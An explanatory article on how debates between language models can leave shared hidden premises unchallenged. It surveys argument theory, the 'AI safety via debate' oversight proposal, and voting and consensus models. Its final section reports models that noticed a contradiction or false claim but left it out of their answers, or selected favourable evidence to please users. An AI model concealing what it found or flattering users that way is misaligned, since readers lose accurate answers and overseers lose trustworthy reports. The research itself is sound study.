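# Hidden premises in debates between language models

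## What is a hidden premise, and how do language models debate?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give wrong answers in fluent prose. Multi-agent debate aims to reduce these errors by having models catch one another's mistakes. Several models, or several copies of one model, answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. Some mistakes, however, come from a hidden premise, which is an assumption that an argument or answer needs but does not state (also called an unstated or implicit premise). If every model in a debate relies on the same hidden premise, they may all fail to question it.

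### Arguments and what they leave out

An argument, in the definition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021), is a structure in which some parts, the premises, support another part, the conclusion. In everyday talk the conclusion is a claim and the stated premise is the reason for it. Someone says: "This bridge carried ten-tonne lorries last year, so it will carry one tomorrow." The claim concerns tomorrow's lorry, and the reason is last year's traffic. That reason supports the claim only if the bridge has not weakened in the meantime, which the speaker never mentions. The argument is therefore an enthymeme, an argument with at least one premise, or its conclusion, left unstated. (The formal version of the term, which Lander University's *Enthymemes* explains, covers only syllogisms: two-premise arguments with one statement missing.)

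The speaker has left out other things too. *Unstated Premises* (Burke, 1985) borrows two labels from the philosopher Robert Ennis. A "back-up" supports a stated premise, and in this example it is that last year's lorries weighed ten tonnes. A "gap-filler" connects the stated premise to the conclusion, and in this example it is that the bridge has not weakened. Philosophers often reserve "missing premise" for gap-fillers, and Trudy Govier, in *The Problem of Missing Premises*, objects to using the looser word "assumption" for them. But a false back-up can undermine an answer as much as a false gap-filler can, so "hidden premise" has to cover both.

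There is no single correct way to word a hidden premise. Suppose someone argues that a bridge will carry a ten-tonne lorry tomorrow because it carried them last year. The premise "If the bridge carried ten-tonne lorries last year, it will carry one tomorrow" completes the argument but is useless, because anyone able to judge that sentence could have judged the original argument. "Bridges never weaken within a year" also completes it, but attributes a sweeping falsehood to the speaker. "This bridge has not weakened since last year" falls between the two, and someone can check it. Burke points out that infinitely many premises would logically complete the argument, which is a practical problem for anyone who wants to score a computer on finding the right one.

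Ennis also distinguished the assumptions an arguer actually used from the assumptions the argument needs. The speaker at the bridge may have read an inspection report or never thought about the girders, but the argument needs the premise either way. With a language model, the needed premises are probably easier to establish, since an analyst can work from the text alone. Identifying the premises the model used requires guessing how it came to write that text.

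### Presuppositions, warrants and conventions

Hidden premises get into an answer by different routes, and the route affects who is in a position to notice them.

Some hidden premises are presuppositions of the question being debated. A presupposition is something a question or sentence takes for granted in order to make sense. "How much longer will the bridge keep its full strength?" presupposes that the bridge has its full strength now. The word "keep" triggers this presupposition, much like "stop" and "continue", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists among the many expressions that trigger presuppositions. Presuppositions are distinctive because they usually remain when a speaker negates a sentence or turns it into a question. "The bridge has stopped carrying lorries", "the bridge hasn't stopped carrying lorries" and "has the bridge stopped carrying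 lorries?" all suggest that it used to carry them. So two models might disagree sharply about how long the bridge will keep its full strength, answering "ten years" and "two years", while both accept that it has its full strength now. To challenge that presupposition, a model would have to refuse to answer the question as worded.

Other hidden premises come in with the reasoning. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin distinguished two questions a challenger can ask. "What have you got to go on?" calls for facts, such as last year's lorries. "How do you get there?" calls for a justification for moving from those facts to the claim, which Toulmin named the warrant. In the bridge example, the warrant would be something like "a bridge that has borne a load can be taken to bear it again". On Toulmin's account, arguers appeal to their facts openly but to their warrants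 only implicitly, so a warrant is normally hidden until somebody asks for it.

Strictly, Toulmin's warrants are general rules, and his layout would put "unless the bridge has weakened" in a separate place, as a condition of exception. *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) argues that later users have often distorted the idea. Computer scientists tend to be less strict about the term. Ku, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLM Debate Unveils the Premise Left Unsaid*, use "warrant" and "implicit premise" interchangeably. One of their test items gives the claim that young people's votes matter and the reason that all votes matter, then offers two possible missing links, that many young people vote or that many don't. In this looser sense, a warrant is the assumption that makes a stated reason count in favour of a claim, so "the bridge has not weakened" qualifies.

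That warrant depends on a deeper one, that the future will resemble the past. Hume argued that nobody can establish this principle without circular reasoning, and Toulmin observed that a person who rejected every warrant of this kind could make no rational predictions. No debate, between people or machines, will settle every premise behind the bridge argument. The narrower premise about this particular bridge is the one worth raising, because an engineer can test it.

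The remaining route is problem-solving. Suppose the models try to calculate whether the bridge will hold. They must decide whether "ten-tonne lorry" means the empty vehicle or the vehicle with its cargo, whether it crosses alone, and whether to treat it as standing still. The question doesn't specify any of this, so a solver adopts conventions or modelling choices to get started. Even sensible choices can determine the answer, and the solver may never mention them again.

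### Unstated and shared are different things

Most hidden premises are true and do no harm. In W. W. Norton's *Implicit Premises*, a textbook chapter, somebody planning a hike says that Sally can't come because she has a broken leg. The speaker doesn't need to add that people with broken legs can't go hiking. The bridge's strength is just as safe to leave out if an engineer passed the bridge as sound this morning. Stating every premise would also make arguments unwieldy. Govier tried to fill every gap in two very simple inferences from a history of science, reached seven or more extra premises, and called the result "a critical and pedagogic monster". But speakers sometimes omit a controversial premise along with the obvious ones. *Arguments IV*, another textbook chapter, warns that one person may reject what seems obvious to another.

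Conversation is useful here because a listener may not share a premise that the speaker leaves unstated. A premise is unstated if the text leaves it out, and shared if the people or models involved all rely on it. If a lorry driver makes the bridge argument to an engineer who has seen rust in the girders, the engineer does not share the unstated premise that the bridge is as solid as ever, and will probably object. Another driver who knows nothing about the rust would share the premise, and the conversation would move on. If the two drivers said the premise aloud, they would still share it, but an engineer who overheard could correct them.

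In a debate between language models, a shared premise is a hidden premise, true or false, that every participant relies on. Because they all rely on it, none of them has a reason to bring it up.

### Three ways to get one answer from several models

Multi-agent debate in its usual form goes back to Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. A typical run, as Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, set it out, has four steps:

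1. Each model answers the question alone.
2. The program running the debate gives each model the answers that the others have just written.
3. Each model writes an updated answer. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The program combines the final answers, typically by taking the most common one.

Du and colleagues mostly ran debates between three copies of one model, over two rounds. Between rounds, they showed each copy the others' solutions and asked, in one version of the prompt, "can you give an updated response". They did not ask the copies to look for assumptions. In this kind of debate, a hidden premise is revealed only if a model points it out without being asked.

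Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found no accepted definition of multi-agent debate. Their own definition requires at least two AI agents that work on the same task and can put forward opposing arguments over multiple rounds, which rules out a single model criticising itself. They also found that most designs end in a vote, more out of habit than because anyone had compared the alternatives. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes one arrangement in which either all the models agree by the end of the debate or a majority vote decides the outcome.

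*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed judged debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose answers they could not check unaided. Two models see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. Because only one can win, each debater is supposed to have an incentive to expose whatever the opponent left out. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and Bali looks better until Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob's answer relied on a premise about travel documents that he hadn't stated. He can then reply that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which gives the judge a specific claim to weigh.

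*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes debate for oversight, in which a judge assesses competing arguments, from debate for answer generation, in which models revise their answers to produce a joint output. Because the two procedures have different purposes, success in one is only weak evidence about the other.

The obvious comparison for multi-agent debate is a majority vote, in which several models answer without seeing each other's answers and the most common answer is chosen. Choi and colleagues treat this as a debate with zero rounds, so any difference between the two should come from the exchange. In 2023, Du and colleagues found that debate did clearly better. On grade-school mathematics, a single model got 77% right, a majority vote 81% and debate 85%; on arithmetic, the figures were 67%, 69% and 82%. Choi and colleagues, using five copies of a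 small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, found that the vote did better across seven tests, scoring 76.9% against 73.8% for the best version of debate. Almost all of that gap comes from one arithmetic test, and the two methods are practically level on the other six.

A debate also uses much more compute than a vote, so some of any gain may come from letting the models reason for longer. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes a control in which each model reconsiders its own answer for the same number of rounds without seeing the other models' answers. This control matters for hidden premises because a model might come to doubt a hidden premise on a second reading, without help from its peers.

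### The bridge in a three-model debate

Suppose a program asks three models, A, B and C, whether a bridge will carry a ten-tonne lorry tomorrow, and tells them that ten-tonne lorries crossed it all last year.

In one debate, A and B answer yes and cite last year's lorries. C also answers yes but adds, "This holds only if the bridge has not weakened since then, and the question gives no information about its condition." After the program passes this to the others, A replies that its own answer had relied on the same assumption, and changes to "yes, provided an inspection finds no damage". B keeps its answer, arguing that bridges rarely lose much strength in twelve months. C also keeps its answer. The premise has now surfaced, so a reader can point to the sentence that states it, see which models accept it and why, and have the bridge inspected. If the program counts only yes and no, the vote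 is still three to nothing for yes, because no model has rejected the premise. A tally of final answers can therefore miss that a premise has surfaced.

In a second version of the debate, no model doubts the bridge. A and B answer as before, but C answers no because it mistakenly believes the bridge has never carried more than eight tonnes. A and B point to last year's lorries, C concedes, and the debate ends with a unanimous yes. The models disagreed and the exchange corrected C's mistake, but none of them mentioned whether the bridge has weakened, and all three final answers assume it hasn't. C began to rely on that premise only when the other two persuaded it. This is silent acceptance, and the transcript would be the same if the bridge had rusted through in January.

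Real transcripts are messier. Du and colleagues print a debate about a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of the model found the correct total of 595 and the other found 225. In the second round, one of them surfaced the hidden premise by writing that the answer of 225 "assumed" the wrong number of emeralds. But it then used a version of the same assumption, got 560, and accepted 595 only in the next round.

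In another of their examples, ChatGPT and Google's Bard worked out how long it takes to download a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute when the computer restarts for 20 minutes after 40% of the file and the download has to start over. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes and Bard 100, both on the false premise that part of the earlier download was kept. After reading Bard's answer, ChatGPT counted the whole file again after the restart and reached the correct answer of 160 minutes. Its new answer no longer relied on the false premise, but neither model ever identified that premise as an assumption.

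## Why might a premise that every debater holds go unchallenged?

In the download example, ChatGPT and Bard gave different answers, so ChatGPT had a reason to reconsider its answer. If both had answered 120 minutes, the debate might have ended at once with the false premise unchallenged. Models may go along with a question's presuppositions even when they work alone, but a debate adds other causes. It may stop too early, give no model a reason to object, or lead models to treat repeated answers as new evidence.

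### Debates that stop when the answers match

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, end a debate at its last round or when the models reach a consensus. To check for consensus, a program extracts a short answer from each response, so that "During the day, the sky is blue" becomes "Blue", and compares these answers without the reasoning behind them. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, describe the same two stopping conditions. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) describes a theoretical design in which several superintelligent systems commit to answers one after another. If the answers are unanimous, the systems don't debate.

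In the first bridge debate, a program that stops at consensus would extract a yes from each of the three responses and end the debate before A or B could read C's caveat about the bridge's condition, which reveals the premise.

Some systems stop even sooner. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) have one leading model answer first. If it assigns high enough probabilities to the words of its answer, the program returns that answer without consulting another model. This assumes that models are right less often when they are less certain, which Yoa and colleagues support with data. The method is a sensible way to save money on average, but a model can also be certain because of a false premise, and then the program skips a check that the question needed.

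Running every debate to a fixed length would not solve the problem by itself. Choi and colleagues did this, and their prompt asked each model to treat the others' opinions "as additional advice" when revising its own. But if three models all answer yes for the same reason, none of them gets any new advice from the others.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much two models could gain from a perfect exchange when deciding whether a response from GPT-4 contains an error. The calculation assumes a judge who picks the right verdict whenever either model has it. Such a judge would eliminate between 18% and 77% of the better model's mistakes, depending on the pair of models and the task. In all the remaining mistakes, both models gave the same wrong verdict, so the judge had no right verdict to choose.

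### What a debater gains by exposing a flaw

In ordinary multi-agent debate, a model gains nothing by objecting. Judged debate is different because the debaters compete. Irving and colleagues built their case for it on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they regard as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. The argument runs roughly as follows:

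1. Only one debater can win, and each debater acts to maximise its chance of winning.
2. If one debater's case contains a false claim, the opponent is able to find it.
3. The opponent improves its own chance of winning by exposing the claim.
4. The judge can recognise the flaw once somebody points it out.
5. A debater who makes false claims should therefore expect to lose, so training should favour honest answers.

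Counting prime numbers shows how a debate could settle a problem too large for the judge. One debater, Alice, states how many primes there are up to some enormous number, and how many there are up to half of it. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again picks the faulty part, and they continue until they reach a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime.

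To challenge Alice's count of primes, Bob must be able to tell which half of it is wrong. Suppose both debaters count 1 as a prime. Alice's total is one too high, but it matches Bob's, so he never objects and the judge never checks whether 1 is prime.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. They trained a program as a judge, which identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six randomly chosen pixels. When two debaters argued for different digits and took turns choosing the pixels, the figure rose to 88.9%. This is encouraging evidence that a judge can learn from competing debaters who know more. But one debater always argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, so the experiment didn't test what happens when both are mistaken.

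Debate usually fails to expose a false premise that both debaters hold, because neither can find the flaw. Irving and colleagues want debaters of equal strength, since a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. They suggest using the same network for both, but if that network has learned that bridges never weaken within a year, both debaters will share the mistake. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations, which should make intentional lies easy to discover. This probably wouldn't help with a shared false premise, because neither debater would be lying.

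Even a debater that can see the flaw may not gain by exposing it. Suppose Alice says a bridge will keep its full strength for ten years and Bob says two. If Bob points out that nobody has checked whether the bridge is at full strength now, he undermines his own answer as much as hers. He can't switch to a third answer, because in this game a debater who changes argument loses. However, Irving and colleagues let debaters choose their opening answers and want judges to reward a well-argued admission of ignorance. Bob could have opened with "nobody can say without an inspection" and attacked Alice's answer from there. He is stuck only if he notices the premise after giving his answer or if somebody else assigned it.

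Another of their variants uses a new pair of agents for every turn, so that a later agent has no incentive to defend what an earlier one said. But the judge must then score individual statements, which may be much harder than picking an overall winner.

The rules also allow both debaters to give the same answer. They still compete to say the most useful true thing, so Bob could in principle win by exposing a hidden premise in Alice's reasoning even though he agrees with her conclusion. This is an advantage over debates that stop at consensus. But the competition is mainly for training the models. Irving and colleagues say that once the models are in use, it is enough to take their opening answers and skip the debate.

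The judge must also be able to recognise the flaw. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, people's tendency to assess an argument by whether it fits what they already believe. A judge who also takes the bridge's strength for granted may dismiss a correct objection. Irving and colleagues also mention the opposite case, in which both debaters accept a premise that the judge rejects. That judge might catch the mistake but couldn't raise it in the basic game, where only the debaters speak. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges could interact with the debaters, so a judge with doubts could ask about them.

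### Replies and revisions to the incentive argument

Later theory has reduced the computation needed to find a flaw. The original proposal assumed that an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which is far beyond any real computer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, which grows much more slowly with the size of the problem. The honest debater can succeed even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. This helps a debater that can recognize a correct step, but one with a false premise would presumably rely on the same premise in the shorter check.

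The claim about lies also concerns ideal play. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* notes that its human debaters, though strong, could make mistakes such as misreading the story they were debating. Irving and colleagues raised the related problem that two trained models might learn to be honest, then forget how to point out flaws because they had so few to practise on.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested whether a judge is more accurate when the debaters are more skilled. They trained a small model, Llama-3 8B, to win debates about short stories that the judge could see only through the debaters' quotations. After training, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. They found no such benefit when they trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent.

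It is less clear how much of debate's advantage comes from rebuttal. In one comparison, giving the judge a case for each answer, without rebuttals, closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and a single one-sided case. Arnesen and colleagues also had one debater defend the correct answer and the other a wrong one in every debate.

Chen and colleagues question whether competition guarantees informative arguments. They treat judged debate as a game of cheap talk, in which sending a message carries no penalty whether it is true or false. If the judge ignores the debaters, they have no reason to say anything informative, and the judge is then right to ignore them. This is an equilibrium, because neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Chen and colleagues prove that in the worst equilibrium the judge's error rate is the same as with no debate, but they accept that other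 researchers have found competitive debates informative.

They also analyse debates that push models towards consensus. The models may discard a disagreement that would have changed the verdict, and the judge's error rate can then only stay the same or rise. Both results start from the requirement that the messages give the judge new information about the right answer. Two debaters don't meet this requirement when they repeat an assumption that the judge also makes.

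### How repeated answers strengthen a shared premise

Estornell and Liu offer a mathematical account of how a group of models can entrench a mistake that its members already make. They suppose that a model's words come from a latent concept, an unobserved idea that shapes the response. One of their examples is a question about whether Abraham Lincoln wrote the letter in the film *Saving Private Ryan*, where the concept is the scene in which the letter is read aloud. Concepts can be much more abstract, and Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, say that a concept can capture premises embedded in the prompt. The premise "The bridge is as strong as it was last year" could therefore be a concept.

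In this account, a model reads the question and the other responses, infers which concepts are likely, and writes its next response accordingly. Estornell and Liu assume that once the concept and the model's parameters are fixed, the next response no longer depends on the question or on what the other models wrote. Their derivation also treats the other responses as independent of one another, given the concept. With θ for a concept, x for the question, z₁ to zₙ for the last round's responses and z′ for the next response, this gives:

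P(z′ | x, z₁, …, zₙ) ∝ Σ_θ P(z′ | θ) × P(x | θ) × P(θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and Σ_θ adds up the contributions of all the concepts. All the probabilities are those of the model about to respond. The first three factors describe what it would write alone, and the remaining factors, which Estornell and Liu call the skew, the influence of the responses it has read.

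Suppose that after reading the question, a model assigns 70% probability to the concept "the bridge is sound" and 30% to "the bridge may have weakened", and that a plain yes is twice as likely under the first concept as under the second. Each yes then doubles the odds that the bridge is sound. Three yeses raise the odds from 7:3 to 56:3, or about 95%, and six raise the probability above 99%, even though nobody has inspected the bridge. If all the answers came from the same untested assumption, the model has counted one piece of evidence several times.

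Estornell and Liu prove three results with this model:

- **Identical models settle on one concept.** As the number of copies grows, the probability that the most likely concept changes from one round to the next approaches zero.
- **Similar responses drown out everything else.** If m responses all point most strongly to one concept, then as m grows, that concept alone determines what the model writes next. Even the question loses its influence. In the bridge example, each extra yes halves the relative weight of "may have weakened", so its weight shrinks towards zero.
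- **Shared misconceptions reduce accuracy.** The more models share a misconception, the lower the group's expected accuracy in the final round.

Under the paper's definition, a model has a misconception if, for more than half of the questions that a true concept could generate, it rates some false concept as a better explanation than the true one. The proof of the accuracy result also assumes that a model with the misconception behaves like a model without it that has been given one extra message conveying the false concept. This assumption is convenient, but real false beliefs may not work that way. The first two results also describe what happens as numbers grow without limit, whereas real debates often involve only a handful of models.

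According to Jin and colleagues, two biases compound. Each model already leans towards the false concept, and the other responses push it further in that direction. Estornell and Liu argue that adding more models is unlikely to help, because models trained on similar data will probably share the misconception. In their example, several models correctly link the song "Take Me Home, Country Roads" to West Virginia but treat West Virginia and Virginia as the same place. All of them give the wrong answer, and none has a reason to correct the others.

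The same formula shows why stating a premise could matter. Suppose the model reads two plain yeses and a third response, "Yes, but only if the bridge has not weakened." If that wording is ten times as likely under "may have weakened", the odds that the bridge is sound fall to 28:30, a probability of about 48%, so the one caveat outweighs the two plain yeses. This requires someone to write the caveat and the model to treat it as evidence about the bridge.

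### Why debate may leave average belief unchanged

Choi and colleagues use a simpler model that counts answers and ignores arguments. Each agent has a positive number, α, for every possible answer. The chance that it gives a particular answer is that answer's α divided by the total. (Formally, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution and then draws its answer from those, but the chances work out the same.) After reading a round of answers, including its own, the agent adds one to an answer's α for each time the answer appeared:

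new α(k) = old α(k) + number of agents that answered k

An agent's belief in the right answer is that answer's share of the total. Choi and colleagues prove that if an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, its expected belief after the next round is the same as its current belief. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. One example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which goes up and down but is not expected to grow or shrink.

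Suppose three agents discuss the bridge, and the right answer is "inspect it first". Each starts with an α of 1 for "inspect" and 2 for "yes", so each has a belief of one third in the right answer. After they read one another's answers, each agent's total α rises from 3 to 6.

| Agents answering "inspect" | Probability | Belief in "inspect" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/27 (30%) | 1/6 (17%) |
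| 1 | 12/27 (44%) | 2/6 (33%) |
| 2 | 6/27 (22%) | 3/6 (50%) |
| 3 | 1/27 (4%) | 4/6 (67%) |

The average belief, weighted by probability, is one third, which is the belief the agents started with. Some debates move the agents towards the right answer and others move them away from it, but these movements cancel out on average.

In this model, an answer gains support only when an agent gives it. If all three agents keep saying yes, the α for "inspect" stays at 1 while the total rises from 3 to 6 to 9, so belief in "inspect" falls from 33% to 17% to 11%. An answer that was never on the agents' list has no count at all.

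A shared premise can make the right answer very unlikely to come up. If the right answer, "inspect", starts with a belief of 1%, there is about a 95% chance that none of the three agents will give it in three rounds. The expected belief in "inspect" is still 1%, because belief rises sharply in the few debates where an agent does mention it. So even when the expected belief stays flat, the right answer may never appear in a large majority of debates.

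The result concerns individual beliefs, and a majority vote can behave differently. If three independent agents are each right two thirds of the time, their vote is right 74% of the time. If debate makes them all agree without improving their average accuracy, the vote is right 67% of the time. Choi and colleagues prove that a vote becomes more reliable as agents are added, provided that each agent is more likely to give the right answer than any other. A shared false premise can break that condition. When three agents are each right a third of the time, their vote is right 26% of the time, and adding agents lowers that figure further.

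Experiments give mixed support to the claim that debate leaves average belief unchanged. Choi and colleagues plotted the average accuracy of five agents over successive rounds and found it essentially flat. But on arithmetic with Qwen2.5-7B, a single model scored 81% and a vote without debate scored 99%. The most common answer was right only 76% of the time after two rounds of debate and 67% after three. Both scores are below the single model's, which suggests that debate did harm on that test.

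### Where real debates depart from the counting model

Real debaters may know different things. Suppose A and B still have a belief of one third in "inspect", but C has read a report of rust and has a belief of 83%, with the same total α. The average belief is 50%. After one round of counting, the expected belief is 42% for A and B and 67% for C, so the average is still 50%. Choi and colleagues extend their proof to such mixed groups, showing that a group-level measure they call collective intelligence stays constant in expectation. But the counting rule gives C's informed answer the same weight as a guess. In a real debate, C could quote the report, which would give A and B a good reason to change their answers while C kept its own.

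Yoa and colleagues use this kind of difference to reconcile Choi's result with a more optimistic one by Hu and colleagues (2025), who also work with latent concepts. In that account, debate can beat a majority vote if at least one agent starts with a correct seed, which is Yoa and colleagues' term for a response that fits the true concept better than any other. When every debater relies on the same false premise, there may be no correct seed.

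Real models can also assess the arguments they read. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) extends the counting model with a "private critique", in which an agent can shift its belief after considering the discussion. If the critique tends to favour the right answer, expected belief in that answer rises and the martingale result no longer holds. But a critique that relied on the shared premise could instead reduce belief in the right answer.

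*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that expected belief in the right answer, which otherwise stays flat during debate, tends to rise if agents give more weight to confident answers and confidence goes with being right. Starting with more varied answers also helps, because the right answer is more likely to be among them, but it doesn't change how the debate then proceeds. Neither method helps much if all the agents are confidently wrong for the same reason.

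Models may also follow the majority more strongly than a simple count would predict. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* uses a model from the physics of social behaviour to predict that the group shifts to a collective bias once the tendency to conform passes a threshold. That threshold depends on how biased the language models are to begin with and how random their answers are.

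Finally, a debater can work out an answer that nobody has given, as ChatGPT did in the download example by redoing the calculation. In the counting model, reading Bard's answer could only have made ChatGPT more likely to repeat it.

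## Do language models object to a false premise when they work alone?

Debaters who can't look anything up will expose a false premise only if at least one of them can recognize it. When tested alone, most models fail to object to many false premises, including some that they reject when asked about them directly.

### How researchers plant a false premise

Some tests use questions with a false presupposition, such as "Why is the bridge's third tower the tallest?" when the bridge has two towers. Two collections from 2023 are CREPE, which takes its questions from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations, and (QA)², which takes them from search-engine queries (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026, *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*). About a quarter of the CREPE questions rest on a false presupposition and the rest are sound, so a model can't score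 well by objecting to everything.

Other tests plant the mistake in a mathematics problem. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to add errors to sound problems. In one, Mariah uses a quarter of a skein of yarn, her grandmother uses half, and a skein is 364 yards long. The altered version adds that Mariah used 182 yards, which is half a skein. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) instead uses problems that have no definite answer because a necessary fact is missing.

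In a third design, an agent (a model that can use tools and take actions) receives a request based on a mistaken belief. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a folder to be deleted and says it is empty, although the folder's record shows one item.

A model has to recall a fact about the bridge to object to the third tower, and it has to read a record to object to the claim about the folder. The yarn problem contains everything needed to find the contradiction, so a lack of outside knowledge can't explain a failure there.

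### How often models object without a prompt

Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 1,200 flawed problems, covering four types of error at three levels of difficulty. Each model saw every flawed problem twice, once as it stood and once with an instruction to check the premises for errors. Another model, o3-mini, judged whether each response correctly identified the flaw. These are the results for seven of the models:

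| Model | Identified the flaw unprompted | Identified it when told to check |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |

Even DeepSeek-V3, the best of the 15 models without prompting, missed most of the flaws, and its score fell from about 48% on the easiest problems to 29% on the hardest. Models did best when one premise directly contradicted another and worst when the mistake was inside a partly worked solution. The unprompted scores may slightly exaggerate the harm, because in one of the four categories the final question isn't about the planted mistake, so a model could ignore it and still give a useful answer.

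Some later models object far more often. Arena, which compares AI models, reports results from BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 nonsensical questions that use real technical terms. The 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting tested clearly rejected between 2% and 91% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91%, GPT-5.4 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 13%, although an earlier version had led Li's unprompted test. Skill at spotting contradictions in mathematics may therefore not carry over to nonsense in law or finance. The set contains no sensible questions, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%.

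More reasoning doesn't reliably help. Arena found that it reduced the rate of clear objections in several families of models, while Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, found a modest benefit. They turned about 13,000 claims into requests at five levels of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence that the claim is true. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, were 2 to 11 percentage points more accurate overall than the same models with little or no reasoning. They still failed to dispute 26% to 42% of the false claims, counting noncommittal answers as failures and including the neutral questions, which presuppose nothing. When the user demanded an article, the failure rate was 37% to 70%.

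### Not knowing, not checking and not saying

A model may fail to object because it lacks the relevant fact, because it has the fact but doesn't check the premise against it, or because it identifies the conflict but leaves it out of the answer. These failures would affect a debate differently. A second copy of the model would probably lack the same fact, but a peer's remark could prompt a skipped check. If a model mentions the conflict only in its private reasoning, the other debaters won't see it.

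To separate ignorance from a failure to check, researchers can present the same falsehood both in a direct question and as part of another request. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models this way, including GPT-5.5, using false statements made from exam questions in five languages. One prompt asked whether the statement was true. In the others, a student wanted search terms related to the statement, or a professor wanted academic papers about it. Most models objected less often to the student and the professor than when asked directly. Across all seven, 65.3% of the responses to the student and the professor contained some objection.

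The two Qwen 3.5 models in the study were exceptions, with only a small gap between the prompts. More than 95% of their reasoning texts contained the word "wait", compared with 2.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers started other responses with "Wait a minute", models objected to more false statements, and in English some matched their rate when asked directly. Those three words contain no information about the statement, which suggests that the models often already had the information they needed to object but hadn't checked the statement. However, some models also objected to more true statements, so part of the gain may have come from a greater tendency to object to any statement.

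Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, examined the internals of one small model, Minerva-7B. They put a false version of each of 25 facts into five kinds of prompt. When the prompt presupposed the falsehood and asked about something else, the model accepted it for 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model accepted it for one to four. These prompts differ in both the wording of the falsehood and the subject of the question, so either could explain the difference.

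Davide and Collovà's next experiment gives stronger evidence that the model had the facts. In 25 cases, the model had repeated a falsehood although the right word was still detectable in its internal activations. They erased the part of those activations associated with the false word, without supplying the right one. The model then gave the correct answer in 11 of the 25 cases. Erasing a random part of the same size produced no correct answers.

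DeepSeek-R1 noticed the contradiction in the yarn problem but gave no hint of it in its final answer. In its working, it rechecked the numbers repeatedly and wrote, "So that contradicts." It then decided to ignore the quarter skein and answered 364 yards. If Mariah did use a quarter of a skein, the total is 273 yards. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* found a similar pattern in problems with a missing fact. Reasoning models often noticed the gap early, hesitated to commit to that judgement, and wrote two to four times as much as they did on ordinary problems. Models without a reasoning stage identified the gap faster.

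Sathyanathan and colleagues read the reasoning behind 240 responses that supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty while reasoning. In 43%, the reasoning showed the model selecting favourable evidence, omitting contrary evidence or misrepresenting facts. The researchers connect this to the user's apparent wish for agreement.

Even when a model does object, the reader may miss it. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, responses to the student and the professor averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three contained the objection. The researchers also showed responses to 300 people. English speakers rated the false statement as inaccurate only 46.7% of the time after reading an explicit refutation, and 28.7% of the time after an indirect objection. Another language model might read more carefully than these participants, but it could still miss a brief caveat in a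 long answer.

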